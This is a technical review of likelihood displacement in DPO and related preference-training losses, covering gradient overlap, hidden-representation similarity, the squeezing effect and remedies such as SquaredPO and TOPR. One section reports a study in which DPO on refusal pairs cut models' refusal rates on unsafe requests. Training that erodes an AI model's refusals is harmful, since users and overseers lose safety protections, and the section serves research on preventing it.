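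Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and gave it a formal definition. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}$ be the model before and after training on a dataset $D$, and suppose that training reduced the preference loss. Displacement has occurred if

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y_w|x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_w|x)$$

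The same comparison for one pair defines displacement on that pair. The definition applies whether the lost probability goes to good responses or bad ones. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a fall is what the theory predicts. Take responses written by the reference model and average their log ratios under any other policy $\pi$:

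$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\Big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the average change in log-probability is zero when the two models agree and negative otherwise. This divergence runs in the opposite direction to the one in the KL penalty. The average falls because a logarithm drops more when a probability decreases than it rises when the probability increases by the same amount. If two responses start at 0.5 each and move to 0.9 and 0.1, their log-probabilities change by +0.59 and −1.61, which averages −0.51.

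Engineers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If that model has learned their distribution exactly, the preferred responses are typical samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and their average implicit reward must equal $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, which is never positive. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses should become less likely. To check, they trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries with and without supervised fine-tuning first. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses declined. Without it, the average reward showed little trend and the preferred responses' reward stayed above zero.

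The preferred response's probability can fall slightly even when DPO finds the optimal policy. In the example from the derivation of DPO, three responses have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. If the reference model writes both responses in each pair and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the winners' log-probabilities are on average 0.08 lower under the optimal policy than under the reference model, and the losers' are 0.58 lower. The winners' average falls because weaker responses win some comparisons, and the optimal policy moves probability from them to the best response.

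*MaPPO* (2025) overstates the argument by summarizing it as proof that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. The identity applies to fresh samples from the reference model, but a training set is a fixed list of responses, and supervised training can easily raise the probability of all of them. The identity also holds for any policy that differs from the reference model, regardless of training method, so it isn't specific to DPO.

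By the same argument, if true rewards span a range $R$, the optimal policy's average fall is at most $R/\beta$, which is 10 for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Much larger falls need another cause. Razin and colleagues also observed falls in models that never had supervised fine-tuning, and those need another cause too.

### Gradients that overlap

The other explanations concern how an update for one response changes the probability of another. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ and $\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities therefore change in proportion to

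$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The difference between these changes is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so the margin always grows. But the probability of the preferred response falls whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues called this coupling gradient entanglement in 2024.

Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.6, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by −0.6 and that of the rejected response by −2.4. The margin improves by 1.8 even though both fall. For the preferred response to fall, the gradients must overlap and $g_l$ must be longer than $g_w$, because the inner product can't exceed $\|g_w\|^2$ when $g_l$ is no longer than $g_w$.

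If each response had its own adjustable score, a training step on a pair could never lower the probability of the preferred response in that pair. Its log-probability would change by $1 - \pi(y_w) + \pi(y_l)$ times the step size, which is always positive. Displacement on a single pair therefore depends on shared parameters.

Responses that share most of their tokens are an obvious source of overlap, and in the 2024 paper *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance. For example, two solutions to a sum might differ only in one digit, with a 4 in one and a 5 in the other. Before that digit, both solutions have the same tokens in the same contexts, so their gradients cancel exactly. After it, the tokens are the same but their contexts differ slightly.

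Suppose the same token comes next in both solutions, with probability 0.9 in the correct one and 0.6 in the wrong one. Suppose also that the model chooses between only two tokens, and consider only the weights of its last layer. The upward push from the correct solution is proportional to the error there, 0.1, and the downward push from the wrong solution is proportional to the error there, 0.4. If the vectors that represent the two contexts have equal length and a cosine above 0.25, the downward push outweighs the upward one even in the correct solution, and the token becomes less likely there too.

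*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap for Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, after supervised fine-tuning and before DPO. The product $g_w\cdot g_l$ was positive for 71.4% of the pairs, so the two gradients usually point in broadly the same direction. Preferred responses may fall less often than that, because a step on a pair lowers the preferred response's probability only if the product also exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. In 81.7% of the pairs the product was smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$, so a step would lower the rejected response's probability. In most of the others, a step would raise both probabilities.

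Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$ between 0 and 1, much as Contrastive Preference Learning does. In the example with lengths 1 and 2, $f = 0.5$ raises the preferred response by 0.2 instead of lowering it by 0.6, but the margin grows by only 0.6 instead of 1.8. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs whenever the gradients overlap, and they recommend values of $f$ near 1. Such values may be too high to reverse the fall. With $f = 0.95$, the preferred response in the example would still fall by 0.52.

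In ordinary chat data, the amount of text two responses share is a poor predictor of whether the preferred one becomes less likely. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs of responses by length-normalized edit distance and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. For almost every group, the preferred responses became more likely. This doesn't rule out Pal's explanation for arithmetic, because chat datasets may contain few pairs that differ by only a token or two.

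### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and two one-token responses. Their prompts come from the Persona dataset, in which a model says whether it agrees with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

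| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
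| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference among many examples or tokens, and the initial supervised fine-tuning. But it also occurred in training on a single prompt with one-token answers, which removes the interference, and further runs without the fine-tuning gave similar results. These factors may make displacement worse, but it can occur without them.

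The last layer of the model shows how training it to prefer "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes". The model summarizes the prompt as a hidden vector $h$, and each token $z$ has an unembedding vector $W_z$. The token's score is $W_z\cdot h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When each response is a single token, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which raises the score of every token whose vector has a positive dot product with that direction.

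In this example, each word's vector has two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for a neutral tone. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which points toward agreement because "Never" is the stronger refusal. Adding this vector to $h$ changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by 2.

| Units moved | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No against Never |
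|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.46 | 126 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.87 | 928 |

The DPO loss decreases throughout because it depends only on the last column. This example holds the token vectors fixed, but Razin and colleagues train them too and find the same two influences. The preferred token's probability falls more when its vector resembles the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between those two vectors.

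For longer responses, the hidden vectors matter too, because each position has its own. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for overlapping gradients, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. The theorem behind it gives each product of two hidden vectors its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive in practice and replaced them all with 1. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the data.

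On UltraFeedback, the CHES score perfectly ranked the groups of 512 pairs by how much the probability of their preferred responses fell, and results on AlpacaFarm were similar. Training on high-scoring pairs made the preferred responses much less likely, while training on low-scoring pairs made them more likely. The similarity of the two responses' last hidden vectors didn't predict the fall.

But part of the score's success may come from length. Over 99% of the products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected response tends to raise the score. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a 100-token preferred response and a 150-token rejected one would score 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues point out this tendency, but their main comparison doesn't include length alone as a predictor.

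Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely, while a step on many pairs at once made many preferred responses less likely. This seems to contradict the one-prompt experiment, but the results are consistent if displacement has sources both within a pair and between pairs. Razin's theory predicts that the preferred response becomes more likely when training on a single pair whose responses are different enough, and it also allows other pairs to make a response less likely. The clearest case is a response that is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another.

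*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue and connects it to pairs of responses that a model represents similarly.

### Refusal training that reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can make a model less safe. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per prompt, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose the preferred one.

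For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The data contained no pairs in which a harmful answer was preferred to a refusal, so the drop wasn't the usual loss of safety that comes from training for helpfulness.

Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs without a refusal, reduced refusals about as much as training on the full dataset. The first result matches the example of "No" and "Never". Both responses in a pair are acceptable, and raising the odds of one over the other moves probability toward answers of the opposite kind.

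Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. These results support the similarity explanation, but low-scoring pairs tend to consist of one refusal and one harmful answer, which train the model to refuse much more directly than two refusals do. Selecting such pairs by their labels, without the score, would show how much of the gain came from clearer examples.

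### The squeezing effect

Pushing down an unlikely response can itself move probability to whatever the model already finds most likely. This is the squeezing effect, which became known through Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, a study of how training on one example changes predictions for others. It comes from the softmax. Lowering the log-probability of token $l$ with a step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

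$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1-p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\,p_j \quad (j \ne l)$$

The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. The table shows the effect of a step of size 1 that lowers the probability of the last token, and of a step of the same size that lowers the probability of the first.

| | A | B | C | D |
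|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After a push against D | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| After a push against A | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Pushing D down raises A's probability by 0.083. D's probability was only 0.01, so most of that gain comes from B and C, which were not pushed directly. Pushing A down instead raises the probability of every other token. When a small step pushes down token $l$, another token $j$ also loses probability if $p_j + p_l$ is less than the sum of all the squared probabilities. This is most likely when the model is confident and the rejected token is already rare.

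This does not always apply to DPO, because a DPO step pushes one response up as it pushes the other down. For two one-token responses to the same prompt, the softmax terms cancel and the scores of all other tokens stay the same, so there is no squeezing. Once longer responses diverge, the terms no longer cancel. In contexts that only the rejected response reaches, the step pushes that response's tokens down with nothing to offset it, which causes squeezing. Shared parameters can carry this squeezing to similar contexts in the preferred response.

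*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the effect to explain why a preferred response that gains probability at first loses it later. The rejected response becomes less likely as training continues, and lowering its probability further makes the effect stronger. DPO reduces the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but only slowly when $\beta$ is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely. It argues that the smaller weight often fails to suppress their gradient.

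*ACPO* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in vision-language models trained with DPO. The implicit reward of preferred responses rose early in training, then dropped markedly after step 1,000. The timing fits the squeezing effect, but interference between pairs could also explain it if that interference grows during training.

Squeezing can't explain the experiment with one-token answers. After fine-tuning, "No" was by far OLMo's most likely answer, so squeezing would have raised its probability. Instead, the probability of "No" fell to 0.01 while that of "Yes" rose, as the geometry of the token vectors predicts. Squeezing better explains late declines in long responses, where the rejected text has become extremely unlikely. Real training runs probably involve both squeezing and the effect of token geometry.

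### Losses that limit the fall

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for the cause in the KL penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the average of a function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses, where $t = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$. The implicit reward then becomes $\beta f'(t)$. The KL divergence is the case $f(t) = t\log t$.

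They prove that two different problems lead to the same DPO loss. One penalizes changes to every response, as intended, and the other penalizes changes only to responses in the dataset. Under the second, unseen responses can gain probability at no cost. If $\hat r$ is the highest reward of any unseen response and the compared responses don't take up all the probability, the best policy under the KL version gives each compared response

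$$t = \exp\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\hat r}{\beta} - 1\Big)$$

A response as good as the best unseen one keeps only 37% of its original probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response worse by 0.5 keeps 0.25%. Since a dataset usually contains two responses per prompt, some unseen response is very likely to be at least as good as the preferred one.

The 37%, or $1/e$, is the value of $t$ at which $t\log t$ is smallest. Pipano and colleagues show that an $f$ whose minimum is at a $t$ below 1 forces a fall of this kind, so they require the minimum to be at 1 or above. The penalty in $\chi$PO doesn't meet this requirement, since its minimum is at 0.57. They choose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at exactly 1, and call the resulting method SquaredPO. This function isn't convex, though earlier work had required convexity. However, the theorem describes optimal solutions to a problem that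 nobody intends to solve, and it doesn't show that training finds them.

In the main experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.21% did. The pattern was much weaker when they trained Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback.

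| Preferred responses that fell in epoch 1 and then | Llama, DPO | Llama, SquaredPO | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell again in epoch 2 | 99.99% | 10.91% | 93.72% | 25.56% |
| Fell in every epoch to the fourth | 99.63% | 4.21% | 35.57% | 1.64% |

The near-certain decline was thus found in one model and dataset. SquaredPO reduced the decline in both settings, but the percentages don't show how far probabilities fell. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but they lost less, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Pipano and colleagues say that their condition is necessary to prevent displacement and that they haven't proved it sufficient.

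GPT-4 also compared the Llama models' summaries with those of the starting model. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% of the time, so it avoided DPO's decline but hardly improved on the starting model by this measure.

The formula for SquaredPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log t/t$, suggests why. The reward never exceeds $\beta/e$, and it begins to decline once a response is 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. For a rejected response, it quickly becomes very negative. With $\beta = 0.01$, the value in these experiments, making a rejected response 100 times less likely gives a margin of 4.6. DPO would need to change the odds by a factor of $e^{460}$ to reach the same margin. SquaredPO therefore holds the policy much closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, and a fairer test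 would tune $\beta$ separately for each method.

Bounded DPO, the mixture-based loss that Cho and colleagues designed to stop the rejected response from dominating, limits the fall more directly. When training on a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, where $1-\lambda$ is the reference model's weight in the mixture. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that probability can fall by at most half. The guarantee doesn't cover each pair in a larger dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

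### Harmless and harmful falls

The size of a drop in probability is a poor measure of the damage. In the one-token experiment, the largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.03, only replaced "Yes" with other spellings of the same word. Gemma's drop from 0.65 to 0.44 was much smaller, but part of the lost probability went to the opposite answer.

Displacement does little harm in open-ended writing. A post has many good summaries, so a model can become less likely to produce the one in the dataset and still write others that are just as good. After one epoch on the Reddit data, Pipano's DPO model had already lowered the probability of many preferred summaries, yet it scored slightly higher than the SquaredPO model on AlpacaEval, even after an adjustment for length. Razin and colleagues likewise infer from DPO's success at general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. With further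 epochs, displacement increased and the summaries got worse, but the experiment doesn't show that displacement caused the decline, since overoptimization lowers quality in several ways.

A fall in the preferred response's probability is riskier when few answers are acceptable and both responses in the pair are already among them. The clearest case is a pair of refusals, because most alternatives to a refusal are harmful answers. A pair of correct solutions to a problem may carry a similar risk, although the fall would matter only if wrong solutions gained probability.

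These cases cannot be told apart from the training loss or the log-probabilities of the recorded responses. In the SORRY-Bench runs, the DPO loss fell while the models became less safe, which Razin and colleagues saw only when they generated new responses and counted the refusals.

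## Had falling likelihood been seen, and treated, before DPO?

The DPO gradient raises the preferred response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. Well before 2023, researchers had found that the lowering is dangerous, because a log-probability has no lower limit and a loss that rewards reducing it can keep decreasing indefinitely. They had also found the usual remedy, which is to keep training on good examples at the same time. Earlier accounts of why the preferred response also loses probability are harder to find.

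### Unlikelihood training

Language models in 2019 repeated themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, had one model continue real passages by always choosing its most likely next token. On average, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of tokens) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They blamed the standard loss and added a term that makes chosen tokens less likely. If $x_t$ is the true next token and $C$ a set of unwanted ones, the loss at each step is

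$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the passage. In a second version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalizes tokens in repeated n-grams. Welleck and colleagues trained on the model's own text because it differs from recorded text, and they cite DAgger on this point. The method reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting real text, so it did not cause a general fall in the likelihood of good text.

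Two features of the loss help to explain this. First, the penalty on an unwanted token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$, which is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.11 at 0.1 and 0.001 at 0.001. The penalty can't go below zero, so making a rare token rarer barely reduces the loss. Second, the other term is the ordinary supervised loss, which keeps raising the probability of the true token.

Welleck and colleagues also derived the effect of a step on the other tokens. With $\alpha = 1$ and one unwanted token $c$, the score of any token $j$ that is neither true nor unwanted changes in proportion to

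$$p_j\left(\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-1\right)$$

If $p_c = 0.8$, the bracket equals 3, so a token with probability 0.1 gains 0.3 and one with probability 0.01 gains 0.03. The most likely of these tokens gains the most, by the same softmax arithmetic that produces the squeezing effect. When $p_c$ is below one half, the bracket is negative and all of these tokens lose. Squeezing in DPO is worst when the rejected text already has low probability, but the unlikelihood term has almost no effect in that case.

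The same derivation implies that the true token always gains. It assumes that each token's score can change independently, so it leaves out the shared parameters through which training on one response can lower the likelihood of another.

### The baseline in the DPO paper

For *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline that they also called unlikelihood, citing Welleck's paper. They describe it as maximizing $\log\pi(y_w|x)$ while minimizing $\log\pi(y_l|x)$, with an optional weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on the second part. The loss is then

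$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)$$

The second term of this loss falls toward minus infinity as the rejected response becomes less likely, whereas the one in Welleck's 2019 loss falls no lower than zero.

Rafailov and colleagues kept the unlikelihood baseline in their film-review experiment, where they tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 1, but dropped it from summarization and dialogue because its output was mostly meaningless. They print two sample summaries. One, of a Reddit post about a woman who hadn't answered her texts, consists of the word "girl" followed by "when" over and over, with a few stray fragments near the end. The other starts "when an old woman was tripping the" and then repeats "when" to the end. Unlikelihood training was invented to reduce repetition, but this version, whose loss has no lower bound, produced severe repetition.

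They believe the cause was "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*". They also use the same samples to argue that DPO needs the weight in front of its gradient. With $\alpha = 1$, the baseline's gradient is the same as DPO's except that every pair's weight is fixed at 1, which also removes the reference model.

The weight protects DPO less when $\beta$ is small. If training has changed a pair's log odds by 100, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.00005 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only to 0.38 with $\beta = 0.005$. With the smaller $\beta$, DPO is close to the unweighted baseline for much of training. This may partly explain why DPO's win rate fell to 0.5% after four epochs with $\beta = 0.005$ in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

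### Negative rewards on old data

The same difficulty arose in a different way in policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples a response $y$ from the current policy, observes its reward $R(y)$ and moves the parameters along $R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. A response with a negative reward becomes less likely, so the policy samples it less often. The updates that lower its probability therefore become rarer, and the process ends by itself.

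It doesn't end if the responses are old. Training is off-policy when another policy, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote the responses. Call that source $\mu$. A bad response then keeps its place in the data however unlikely the current policy has made it. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, show that with rewards of 1 and −1 the unmodified update maximizes

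$$\sum_{\text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\;\sum_{\text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The first sum can't exceed zero, but the second part grows without limit as the probability of any one bad response approaches zero.

This can make a good response less likely. Suppose 60% of the data is one good response and 40% is one bad response. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 scores 2.70, while one that gives them 0.45 and 0.000001 scores 5.05. The second policy scores almost twice as high, even though it makes the good response half as likely and gives 55% of the probability to responses that aren't in the data. Suppressing the bad response further adds only 0.001 to its expected reward.

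The reason was in print by December 2016. Le Roux (2016), in *Efficient iterative policy optimization*, was working on bids for online advertising, where a company could release a new policy only every few hours or days and had to learn as much as possible from each batch of logs. He built on methods that replace the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ with something easier to optimize, using the inequality

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} \;\ge\; 1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

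Multiplying by a positive reward preserves the inequality, so raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on expected reward. Multiplying by a negative reward reverses the inequality, and the right-hand side is no longer a lower bound. Suppose a response with reward −1 is now a hundredth as likely as it was under $\mu$. Its true contribution, divided by $\mu(y)$, has risen from −1 to −0.01 and can never exceed zero. The logarithmic version has risen from −1 to 3.6, and would reach 12.8 if the response were a millionth as likely.

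Le Roux points out that earlier methods of this family, such as Kober and Peters's PoWER (2009), required positive rewards. Adding a constant to every reward satisfies the requirement, but he shows that it also adds a KL penalty toward the old policy, so a single very bad outcome can slow down all learning. Discarding the bad outcomes avoids the slowdown but loses the guarantee. His solution keeps the logarithm for positive rewards and uses an exponential bound for negative ones, which levels off as the bad action becomes unlikely. He says that the logarithmic bound fails for negative rewards, which the 2025 paper calls a different way of expressing its own result, but he doesn't describe a policy collapsing.

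Advantage-weighted regression avoids the problem because its exponential weights are never negative. A poor action therefore loses probability only because better actions gain it. With a temperature of 1, for example, an action whose advantage is 2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose advantage is −3 gets 0.05.

### Tapering the downward push

Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 solutions from Llama 3 8B for each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They marked each solution right or wrong and trained the model on them for one epoch without a KL penalty. With unmodified REINFORCE, the model improved at first, but its performance then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the grader needed to find an answer.

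PPO stopped improving early because it ignores a response once the response's probability has moved more than a set amount, here 20%, from its old value. Most of the data therefore soon had no effect. DPO did better than either, but its accuracy fell well short of the new method's.

That method, tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), leaves the updates for good responses alone and multiplies each downward push by

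$$\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)$$

The push therefore fades as the bad response becomes unlikely, much as it would if the policy were sampling its own data. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper limit, but that it has none if some rewards are negative and the multiplier has any floor above zero.

The multiplier lets us compare DPO with the other losses. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes against a rejected response that started with a probability of 0.5, assuming the preferred response's probability hasn't changed. It leaves out constant factors and treats each response as a single token.

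| Current probability | Unmodified REINFORCE | Unlikelihood | TOPR | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |

DPO's weight also fades as the rejected response becomes less likely, but slowly at common settings. With $\beta = 1$, it fades as fast as TOPR's. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.01 only after the rejected response has become about $10^{20}$ times less likely. Over 200 tokens, that means cutting each token's probability by about a fifth. An ordinary training run could reach that point, but the weight would stay large for a long time before then.

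The experiments also produced a fall in likelihood outside DPO. When few of the training solutions were correct, training tended to lower the probability of most of the solutions in the data, including the correct ones. TOPR recovered because its push on a correct solution doesn't depend on the solution's current probability. A version that applied the multiplier to both correct and incorrect solutions did not recover, because a correct solution that had become ten times less likely also received a tenth of the push.

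Ordinary importance sampling, with no cap on the ratio, did as well as TOPR under the default settings, where about a third of the solutions were wrong, but its average gradient size kept growing. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of wrong solutions to 60% and relaxed the limit on gradient size, training with importance sampling increased the model's bad solutions from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

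Le Roux and colleagues note in passing that DPO can lower the probability of the good response too, but they cite neither Welleck's paper nor any of the 2024 work on likelihood displacement.

### Lowering the baseline

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) changes the size of the rewards instead. It multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ by $r-V$, where $V$ is an adjustable baseline. Lowering $V$ puts more emphasis on good responses, and raising it puts more on punishing bad ones. The choice of baseline changes what the policy learns in off-policy training, whereas in on-policy training it affects only how noisy the gradient is.

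*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows why. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the responses to a prompt, and set the baseline below it by an amount $\delta$. Each response's term then splits in two:

$$(r-\bar r+\delta)\log\pi(y) \;=\; (r-\bar r)\log\pi(y) \;+\; \delta\log\pi(y)$$

The first part is REINFORCE with the usual baseline, and the second is supervised training on every response in the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets them the same way and adds that the supervised part counters overestimated rewards. The supervised part leads to a guarantee that depends on how well the data covers a single policy, as guarantees from pessimism do.

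The baseline also controls what happens to unseen responses. If each response to a prompt has its own score, an update on the whole dataset changes the score of an unseen response $u$ in proportion to

$$-\pi(u)\,(\bar r - V)$$

The scores of unseen responses fall when the baseline is below the average reward, rise when it is above, and don't change when the two are equal. DPO is the equal case, because it pushes the two responses in a pair equally hard in opposite directions.

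This may explain the missing answers in the REINFORCE experiment, which used no baseline ($V = 0$). When all 16 solutions to a hard problem were wrong, $\bar r = -1$, and training pushed the model away from all of them and toward anything else, including text with no answer. Subtracting the average reward for the problem, as GRPO does, would have given these solutions no weight. A baseline below $-1$ would have made the model imitate them slightly, which is a drawback of an anchor that includes bad responses.

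TOPR and asymmetric REINFORCE seem to support opposite weightings of good and bad responses. Asymmetric REINFORCE, Arnal's method, puts less weight on bad responses, while TOPR did best on GSM8K when good responses made up only 10 to 20% of the total weight. With a dataset that is half correct, reaching that share requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, well above the average reward of zero. The methods differ because TOPR tapers its downward pushes, so it can use many of them. Those pushes also help, since training on correct solutions alone was stable but much less accurate. Asymmetric REINFORCE has no taper, so it has to weaken the downward pushes from the start.

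*BAPO* (2025) reports a related result for PPO-style training, where clipping limits determine which tokens contribute to the updates. Relaxing the lower limit, which let in more unlikely tokens from bad responses, worsened performance and made the policy lose randomness faster. Relaxing the upper limit, which let in more unlikely tokens from good responses, improved performance. The experiments were preliminary, but the loss of randomness is what squeezing would produce.

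### Supervised terms before and after DPO

The oldest of these remedies, and still the most common, is a supervised term that keeps good examples likely. Unlikelihood training included one in 2019. In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu added a behaviour-cloning term to an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm to make TD3+BC, in which the policy maximizes the estimated value of its action minus the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. They added the term to keep the policy away from actions whose values were overestimated, not to counter falling likelihood, since TD3+BC does not penalize recorded actions.

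The sequence-calibration methods had a purpose closer to DPO's. Zhao and colleagues' 2022 method widened the gap between the log-probabilities of better and worse outputs and used a regularizer to keep the model close to the original. SLiC-HF (2023) applied the idea to human preferences and kept a supervised term. RRHF (2023) ranked several responses and added a supervised loss on the best one.

A different remedy reduces the downward push on the rejected segment. Contrastive Preference Learning does this with a weight $\lambda$, which Hejna and colleagues say they adapted from An and colleagues' 2023 work on learning from preferences in offline reinforcement learning. They chose it because it performed best among the regularizers they tried. They don't discuss a fall in the probability of preferred actions, though the weight can limit it.

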